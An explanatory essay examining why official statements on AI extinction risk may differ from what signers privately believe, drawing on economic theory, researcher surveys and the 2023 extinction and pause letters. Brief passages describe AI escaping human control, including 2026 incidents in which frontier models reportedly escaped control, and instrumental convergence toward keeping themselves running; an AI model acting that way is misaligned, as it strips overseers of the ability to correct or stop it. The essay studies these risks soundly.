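# Why official statements on AI risk differ from what their signers believe

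## What counts as a gap between statement and belief

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but "express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he was right, the statements that AI's builders sign understate how dangerous they think it is. Sceptics suspect that the builders overstate the danger instead. Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, reports that they see the industry's warnings as part of a push to make its products seem all-powerful.

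An official statement is a text or testimony that someone gives in a public role. Examples include summit declarations, signed open letters, answers at a hearing, company safety policies, and legal filings such as a share prospectus, in which a company must tell investors about the dangers to its business (its "risk factors"). A private belief is what a person thinks is true. Other people can't observe it, so they have to infer it from evidence such as an anonymous answer or an internal memo.

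Most of the statements concern the work of frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The main fear is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. He expects that without "more robust alignment" people will "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence, and that most of them could then die.

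Researchers often compress such fears into one number, p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but these numbers are hard to compare. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, gives 10 to 20% for extinction, while Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives more than 10% for extinction within the next decade. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives 25% for things going "really, really badly", which may or may not mean that everyone dies. Inside a company, 10% can also be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would an aircraft maker's one-in-ten odds of a crash. Anyone who alleges a gap must therefore first check that the statement and the belief concern the same outcome over the same period.

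### Words against beliefs, words against deeds

People who call AI leaders insincere often fail to distinguish between leaders who say things they don't believe and leaders whose institutions act contrary to what the leaders say.

On 13 September 2026 Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. His essay of the previous day had proposed pacing AI development but specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) compares the remark with the essay and concludes that Amodei agreed only with the diagnosis and gave up nothing by doing so. That may be a fair complaint about Amodei's conduct, but it is no reason to think he misreported his beliefs. If anything, he had just brought his public statements closer to what Coxon said executives admit in private.

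OpenAI offers a similar case. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Two days later the company told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Pachocki may still have believed what he wrote, because a chief scientist does not decide alone what a company trains, and he might also think that training the model is the safer of two bad options. An action is evidence of a person's beliefs only when that person controls it and no other motive explains it, and AI companies nearly always have another motive.

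### Preference falsification, cheap talk and costly signals

Timur Kuran, an economist and political scientist at Duke University, coined the usual term for the gap between words and beliefs. Preference falsification is saying in public something other than what one privately thinks, because of expected rewards or penalties. His book on the subject, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures". In Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), he gives the example of friends choosing how to spend an evening. Each agrees to a film to seem cooperative, though hardly any of them want to see one. Afterwards they all tell the host they enjoyed it, so they will probably watch another next time.

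Kuran distinguishes this from self-censorship, which is keeping quiet. He recalls a university department whose members raised doubts about a hiring plan in private but not in the meeting. The film-goers went further, because they claimed a wish they did not have. Similarly, an AI executive who leaves extinction out of a speech has withheld a belief, while one who calls the risk negligible but privately puts it at 20% has falsified it. Coxon's "couch their phrasing" could describe either. Kuran's theory is mainly about wants, but he extends it to the information behind them. A p(doom) is such information, because it underlies a person's view of how fast AI should advance.

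Rasmusen (1998), reviewing the book, objects that its theory largely takes three basic quantities as given: what people gain from the outcome itself, from expressing themselves and from their reputation. Without some measure of these, almost any mild statement can be read as misrepresenting the speaker's beliefs.

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, can help explain when a listener should believe a statement. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or break without penalty. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, calls it "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a job interview to show that it can still be informative. An employer, Rayco, has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and thinks the applicant, Sally, is equally likely to have high or low ability. If Sally is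 happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie about it, and Rayco can believe her.

Farrell and Rabin then suppose that the demanding job pays better, so that a low-ability Sally gets a payoff of 2 from it and only 1 from the undemanding job. She now claims high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim. Rayco gains 1 from correctly placing a high-ability worker and 3 from correctly placing a low-ability one. If the two types are equally likely, the undemanding job yields Rayco 1.5 on average and the demanding job yields 0.5. Rayco therefore gives every applicant the undemanding job, including the high-ability applicants who told the truth.

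Official statements on AI look most like a further case, which Farrell and Rabin take from earlier work by Crawford and Sobel. Sally's ability can have any value *t*, and she would like Rayco to believe it is *t* + *b*, somewhat better than the truth. If Rayco subtracts a fixed discount *c* from whatever she claims, she adds it back and claims *t* + *b* + *c*, so Rayco learns nothing from exact claims. Rough claims can still be informative. If Rayco distinguishes only broad categories of ability, Sally does better to name her true category, because claiming the next one up may land her in a job she cannot handle. The larger *b* is, the coarser the categories have to be. If the speaker is instead an executive who would like the public to think the danger a little smaller or larger than the executive does, the model predicts vague wording, even if the executive tells no lies.

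A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a belief because someone who did not hold the belief would lose a lot by doing it. The standard example is a university degree. Econlib's *Michael Spence* explains that Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, showed why highly productive workers might get formal education to prove their productivity to employers who cannot see it. The degree works as proof only if less able people would lose more than they gained by getting one.

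### Evidence for private belief, from strongest to weakest

Anonymous surveys deserve the most weight as evidence of what a group believes, because respondents gain nothing by giving the expected answer. They also gather many opinions, which helps because, as the entry *Cheap Talk* in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics notes, a single expert's information gets noisier the more biased the expert is, and consulting additional experts helps. But who replies and how the questions are worded can bias the results. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question named loss of control as the cause. An outcome from one cause cannot be likelier than the same outcome from any cause, so neither figure is a precise measure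 of the field's opinion. Anonymous surveys also can't show what a particular chief executive thinks.

The best evidence of what a named person believes comes from documents that a court compels or an insider leaks, because people write these for colleagues and usually don't expect the public to read them. But the litigant or leaker chooses which pages come out, normally the damaging ones. People may also tailor internal memos to their readers, as when a founder stresses danger to recruit worried researchers or plays it down to calm investors.

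Personal sacrifices are another kind of evidence about what people believe. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to inflate the company's value. He had been there only four months, though, and he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Acts like this show that someone believes something strongly, but not exactly what, since people also resign because of exhaustion or a quarrel. Relying on them also over-represents the most alarmed people. Those who stay might be calm, or they might be just as frightened but think they can do more good inside the company.

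Sworn testimony is good evidence of what someone wrote or said on a given date, because the law can punish a witness for a false statement of fact. It is weaker evidence of what a witness expects to happen. If a witness tells a committee that "the risks are manageable," no prosecutor can prove that the witness privately thought otherwise, and the witness is still speaking to the public.

Colleagues' reports, such as Coxon's about executives, are the weakest evidence of what someone believes. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that Coxon produced no emails, screenshots or specific instances. People also confide in those likely to sympathise, so a worried researcher will tend to hear from worried executives. Such reports are somewhat stronger when insiders with something to lose agree with them. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research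 team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios. In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger states his own belief under his own name when he gives a figure of 10%, but his "we really do earnestly believe" is a report about other people and so is weaker evidence.

### Six explanations and how to test them

Suppose the evidence does show a gap. Six explanations compete to account for it, and they make different predictions.

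| Explanation | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money and political incentives | Warnings soften as the speaker's stake grows, and sharpen once the speaker leaves | The speaker uses the same words after the incentive reverses |
| Wording agreed by consensus | Early drafts are stronger than the final text, and signers go further when they write alone | Signers are just as mild when they write alone |
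| Pluralistic ignorance | People underestimate their colleagues' concern, and speak up once they learn of it | People judge their colleagues' views correctly and still keep quiet |
| Competition | Worried people support binding limits that would also hold back their rivals | They oppose such limits, or race on when rivals offer to stop |
| Real disagreement | Anonymous answers vary widely, and signers of mild texts are mild in private too | Private answers cluster well above the strength of the text |
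| Exaggeration | Internal documents and anonymous answers are calmer than the public warnings | Private fear exceeds public fear, or speakers lose money by warning |

Money is a difficult explanation for the gap because it could lead companies either to exaggerate the risk or to play it down. In December 2024, *Obsolete*'s *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collected statements about the danger from the heads of the largest technology firms to test the popular claim that talk of extinction serves the industry. Nearly all played the danger down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, compared AI to a microwave oven. Elon Musk was the only serving head of such a firm to call it an existential risk outright. *Obsolete* also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Mark Zuckerberg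 met Musk in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings because he was concerned about what lawmakers would think of companies like Facebook. The pressure to sound cheerful persists. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei mentions people who want Anthropic to run a marketing campaign "with a positive spin".

*Obsolete* found that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had become more optimistic as their companies grew, and attributed this to investors, lawyers and regulators. The trend did not last. By September 2026, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman was among the OpenAI leaders warning of what Axios calls a "scary, uncontrollable phase". Either the incentives had changed or something else outweighed them.

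A consensus text can differ from what its signers believe without anyone being dishonest. It takes effect only if no participating government objects to its wording, so the most reluctant government determines how strong it is. A gap can also arise without any penalty for speaking, through pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group hold a view and each wrongly thinks that most others do not. Kuran's film-goers are an example. They were misled by a second-order belief, which is a belief about what other people believe. An honest show of hands would have left them free to spend the evening differently, but it would change little where people keep quiet for money.

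Competition mostly explains the gap between words and deeds. Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if a careless rival builds superintelligence first and at 15% if the executive's own company does. Racing then looks responsible, even though no one would accept a 15% chance of collapse for a bridge. Coxon describes Anthropic in almost these terms, as "locked in a race to get there first" because its staff trust no one else to act responsibly. The reasoning is convenient for those who use it, and Coxon told Mills that it sometimes rests on "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Support for binding rules is a good test of whether companies mean it, because a rule that held everyone back would remove the reason to race. Google, OpenAI and Meta did badly on this test when they opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which Obsolete calls the first real American attempt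 at binding AI safety rules.

Real disagreement is an easily overlooked explanation. Calcalistech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes Coxon's view that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If so, a mild statement from some of them may accurately reflect a mild belief, and a joint letter will understate the fears of some signers and overstate those of others.

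Economic theory gives a reason to expect exaggeration. The economist Kartik modelled a speaker who is penalised for lying and found that inflated language arises however large the penalty. According to Axios, critics of the AI companies think the motive is that warnings raise valuations and invite regulation that would favour the dominant firms. But some of the companies opposed Senate Bill 1047, which makes the regulatory motive less plausible for them. *Obsolete* also quotes an employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the subject "in very private settings" with nearly everyone relevant and usually found "quite a genuine concern". This is limited evidence against exaggeration, because the employee is anonymous.

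## Anonymous surveys of AI researchers

Anonymous surveys draw on thousands of people rather than one unnamed employee, but the two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In one, about 3% of researchers named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, as their greatest worry about AI. In the other, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and more than four in ten respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. Taken alone, the first result suggests that mild official statements match what most researchers believe, while the second suggests that the statements greatly understate it.

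### An open question about the greatest worry

The 3% figure comes from a University College London (UCL) survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team gathered 43,325 AI papers from a website where researchers post work before journals review it, then emailed 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 71% had a PhD.

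The survey asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use, such as crime, was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, slightly less than the worry that AI systems are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can follow (3.8%).

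Respondents were also fairly optimistic about AI overall. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. It added that they responded before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey results cast doubt on their inference that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable.

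The 3.4% also depends on how the team defined its categories. The team might have coded a fear of losing control of AI as existential risk, but also as "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) or "disempowerment" (1.0%). These five categories add up to 12%, more than any single category, though the sum counts some people twice because one answer could receive up to three codes. Combining categories also raises the total for concerns about how people use AI, with nearly 25% of answers mentioning malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. However the answers are grouped, only a small minority named anything like extinction or loss of control first.

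### A question that asks for a probability

The 5% figure comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, the research group whose 2022 results appeared earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The response rate was 15%. To test the effect of wording, the team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

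| Version of the question | Respondents | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The middle row shows the same odd result as in 2022, when the narrower question, about loss of control, also got the higher median. Different people answered each version, so respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves, and in 2022 only 149 and 162 people answered the two questions. The most likely reason is that describing how a disaster would happen makes it easier to imagine.

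In a separate question, nearly everyone also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes "(e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least 5% to the extremely bad ones. A researcher can therefore sign a hopeful statement about AI in good faith and still think that AI might end in catastrophe.

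The median researcher was less worried than the leaders who speak most openly about the danger, such as Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, as one would expect if the leaders were exaggerating. But Hinton is hardly an outlier, since between 41% and 51% of the anonymous researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that includes disempowerment as well as extinction. The survey also covered authors across the whole field, most of whom don't help draft company statements.

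### How both surveys can be right

A researcher can honestly give different answers to two surveys without changing her mind, because the surveys ask different questions. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this century and a 95% chance that criminals use it to do serious harm. If UCL asks what worries her most, she may well say misuse, which she thinks is much more likely and can already see happening. If AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction, she will say 10%.

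If 100 researchers were exactly like her, 0% would name existential risk in answer to UCL's question, while their median answer to AI Impacts' question would be 10%. If three of the 100 instead put extinction at 90% and everyone else put it at zero, probably 3% would name it in answer to UCL's question, and the median probability would be 0%. The share of people who name a risk first is therefore almost no evidence of how likely the rest think it is.

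She might also answer UCL's question differently if she weighed each danger by its size. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, a total that almost no other worry on UCL's list could match. But few people convert their fears into expected deaths, and the wording "most worries you" doesn't require it. The answers mix how likely a harm seems, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and whether the respondent feels able to do anything about it.

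The AI Impacts survey provides good evidence that the question affects these results more than the choice of respondents does. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, including deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked only seventh by extreme concern. The survey is famous for its estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, but it also found that researchers were more concerned about misinformation, much as UCL did.

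Asking for a probability also causes problems, because it raises extinction with people who may never have considered it and asks them for a number even if they have no idea. Grace and colleagues found large wording effects on less emotive subjects too. When they asked how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, the combined answer was 17 years. When they instead gave a number of years and asked for the probability, the answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

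Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Some of the graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. If AI researchers respond similarly, their 5% estimate might mean very little.

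In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that the 5% figure isn't just a slip by people unused to small probabilities, since someone who meant 0.0001% would type 0 or 1, not 5. If it were a slip, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject would be expected to give lower figures than the rest, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. These replies are reasonable, but they support only the rough size of the number. The surveys show that many researchers regard catastrophe as a real possibility, but they can't show whether the field's actual estimate is 3% or 12%.

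### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

Each team has accused the other of poor methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that the AI Impacts survey was "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings" and point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a similar suspicion of alarmist bias. Grace notes that only about 4% of the people UCL contacted are included in its results. UCL reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts every survey started. The 4,260 responses it analysed are 4.3% of the invitations, and the team excluded about a fifth of completed surveys.

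AI Impacts did more to keep worried researchers from dominating its sample. It paid people to take part, and its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Its best check was to look separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, which makes it hard to attribute the result to activists. But this also means that part of the evidence for expert concern comes from people who say they have hardly considered the matter.

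The choice of experts can change the answer much more than these biases do. Grace and colleagues report that when Karger's team asked about AI causing extinction by 2100, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40 to 60% band among people arriving at a Harvard talk on AI and extinction, who were asked an adapted form of the AI Impacts question. People who attend such a talk are likely to be worried already, and it took place more than two years later, but no simple correction for these differences would bring 50% down to 5%.

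The definition of a catastrophe matters just as much. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts from industry, universities, government and community groups, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they report that the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, as a single severe hurricane can. This definition helps explain why the result sounds far worse than anything in the AI Impacts survey.

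### Concern and familiarity

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About 77% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth or so must have agreed with both of the first two statements. These views are compatible, and someone who holds both could dislike an alarming open letter without thinking the risks it describes are imaginary.

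Field also asked how well respondents knew ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's summary says that only 21% had heard of it, which contradicts its own results. People who knew the idea were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

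The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, who were likely to know the terms and to worry.

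Field's survey included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts. One was a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and another, included as a comparison, was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and Field could not establish that any text had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them. Much of the disagreement looks real. Some respondents thought of AI as a tool that people can switch off, others as an agent that may resist, and each view came with matching opinions about risk and how fast to build AGI.

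### Company staff and newer surveys

These surveys provide little evidence about the views of staff at frontier AI companies, which would be more useful for judging company statements. In UCL's sample, researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field's roughly 18 industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. Both results hint that people in industry are less worried, but a "firm" could be a bank or a maker of medical software. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome. That doesn't refute Marks's claim that senior people at Anthropic worry more, because a company founded by people worried about AI may not resemble the field as a whole.

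The large surveys are also getting old. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but when Grace wrote her *FAQ*, it still described the results as "coming soon", and the 2023 paper had only just appeared in a journal. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a more recent survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted after three years of rapid advances, but the size of any shift is unclear, because preferring a slower pace is not quite the same as favouring a slowdown, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher.

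People close to government have also grown uneasy. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of the American national security practitioners and policymakers surveyed put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the limit they would accept to keep the country's lead in AI. They answered before the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 in which frontier models escaped human control. The respondents set their own limits, so the 61% can't be converted into a p(doom), but it suggests that many of them think the present course is too risky.

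### Measuring pluralistic ignorance

Even if many researchers and officials are uneasy, they might keep quiet because each thinks few colleagues agree. To test for this pluralistic ignorance, a survey has to ask respondents what they think and what share of the group they believe would say the same. Suppose 60% of a company's staff privately favour a slowdown, but their average guess is that 25% do. The gap of 35 percentage points measures how much the staff underestimate support for a slowdown among their colleagues.

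In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. On an 11-point scale, students put their own comfort a little above 5 and the average student's at about 7. Students can't on average be less comfortable than the average student, so they were overestimating one another's comfort. They hid their own unease, but when classmates drank without visible unease, they assumed those classmates felt none. In a later part of the research, male students' own attitudes shifted over the term towards what they mistakenly believed was the norm.

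Climate researchers have since found much larger gaps. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed more than 6,000 Americans and found that 66 to 80% supported major climate policies, but the average estimate of that support was only 37 to 43%. Andre and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming. About 69% said yes, while respondents on average guessed that 43% of their fellow citizens would.

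People who are unsure tend to guess near 50%, so they seem to underestimate any large majority. But in the American study the guesses fell below half, so this tendency alone can't explain them. Selection bias is a more serious problem for surveys of AI researchers. If 4% of the people invited answer a survey, and worried people are more likely to answer, the survey will overstate how many are worried. Respondents who correctly guess that most of their colleagues are calm will then seem to be wrong.

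*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, asked specialists in language technology for their own views and for their predictions of how others would answer. Only about one in six agreed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents expected nearly half to agree. The guess near 50% could reflect caution, but it suggests that researchers may think an opinion is common because it is voiced loudly. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% of respondents in the same survey thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

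The UCL, AI Impacts and Field surveys report what researchers think about extinction, not what they suppose their colleagues think. AI Impacts came closest to measuring the latter when it asked 671 researchers how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research. More than half (55%) said almost entirely or to a large extent. Pluralistic ignorance could easily take hold in a field where the median member gives catastrophe a 5% chance and most members attribute other people's worries largely to misunderstanding. But respondents may have been thinking of the general public, whose worries they could dismiss while judging their colleagues correctly. The idea that pluralistic ignorance explains mild statements about extinction is therefore an inference from these surveys, not something they measured.

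The forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes surveying researchers at frontier companies as one stage of a plan for a conditional pledge to walk out. Its provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers' willingness to sign depends heavily on what they expect the others to do, so such a survey would have good reason to ask about colleagues' views as well as the respondent's own.

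## The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signers agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", like work on other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too.

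### Who wrote it and who signed

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor then at Cambridge. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction was "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, instead described a form of pluralistic ignorance. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes his view that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many would admit to worries in private. Both men wanted signatures, so neither is a neutral witness, but Krueger's account gets some support from Hinton, who said he left Google that month so that he could speak more freely about the dangers.

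According to Roose, the organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached the leading AI companies, where some employees signed. By its release on 30 May, more than 350 people had signed. Hinton's early support would have helped whichever explanation was right, because it showed nervous researchers both that others were worried and that signing was unlikely to end their careers.

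Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, signed too. So did the heads of three frontier companies: Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Other signers included Microsoft's chief technology officer, a US congressman, several professors at Chinese universities, Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The Center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

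### What a signer agreed to

Hendrycks kept the text short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign it. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also worried that with a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). The sentence therefore contains no probability, no date and no explanation of how AI would kill everyone, who should act or what they should do. A signer could favour a ban on training large models, a system of licences, more money for alignment research, or even building superintelligence as fast as possible so that a less careful rival doesn't get there first.

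In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) took "global priority" to be as demanding as it sounds. They argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that other dangers from AI were much more urgent than extinction. In their view, if the signers thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Lazar and his co-authors suspected that most signers actually thought runaway AI was some way off.

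An executive who expects rivals to carry on can answer this challenge by saying that closing one company's data centres might achieve little. But the challenge is harder to dismiss now than it was in 2023. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

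The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war can also be read much more mildly. Two days after the release, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and thought that spending as much effort on it as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

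A signer could think the risk of extinction from AI was well below 1% and still call it a global priority without exaggerating. Even the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in Karger's study comes to about 30 million expected deaths, roughly four times the number that governments have reported from covid-19.

Some newer forecasts support the same conclusion. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. The forecasts give a less than 5% chance that AI kills around a billion people by 2050, and an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. These figures don't concern extinction, and "less than 5%" could mean far less. But if the true figure is near 5%, AI accounts for about half of the total risk, which would easily justify listing it beside pandemics.

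### The letter that asked for a pause

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The letter also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and tracking of large pools of computing power. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) added that the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

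More than 31,000 people eventually signed the open letter, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but Roose found few names from the leading AI companies. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Hinton signed only the May sentence. Stuart Russell signed both texts, and so did Bengio, as his institute, Mila, confirmed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Musk and Wozniak were not on the May list when it came out.

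Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarks that the 22-word statement hardly has more nuance, though it drops the pause. Altman wasn't necessarily being inconsistent, because it is reasonable to want detail in a call for action but not in a statement that calls for none. Still, the simplest explanation for the different lists of signers is that the pause letter called for a sacrifice from the companies and the statement did not.

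A statement that makes a specific demand also loses people who think the demand is too weak. Worley (2023), in *Statement on AI Risk*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, signed the May statement after declining to sign the March pause letter. He had objected that a six-month pause did not go far enough. Refusing to sign the pause letter therefore didn't prove that someone was unworried about AI. Those who did sign could also have had self-interested motives. Musk, who signed it, launched his own AI company, xAI, within months, and a pause by OpenAI would have helped it catch up.

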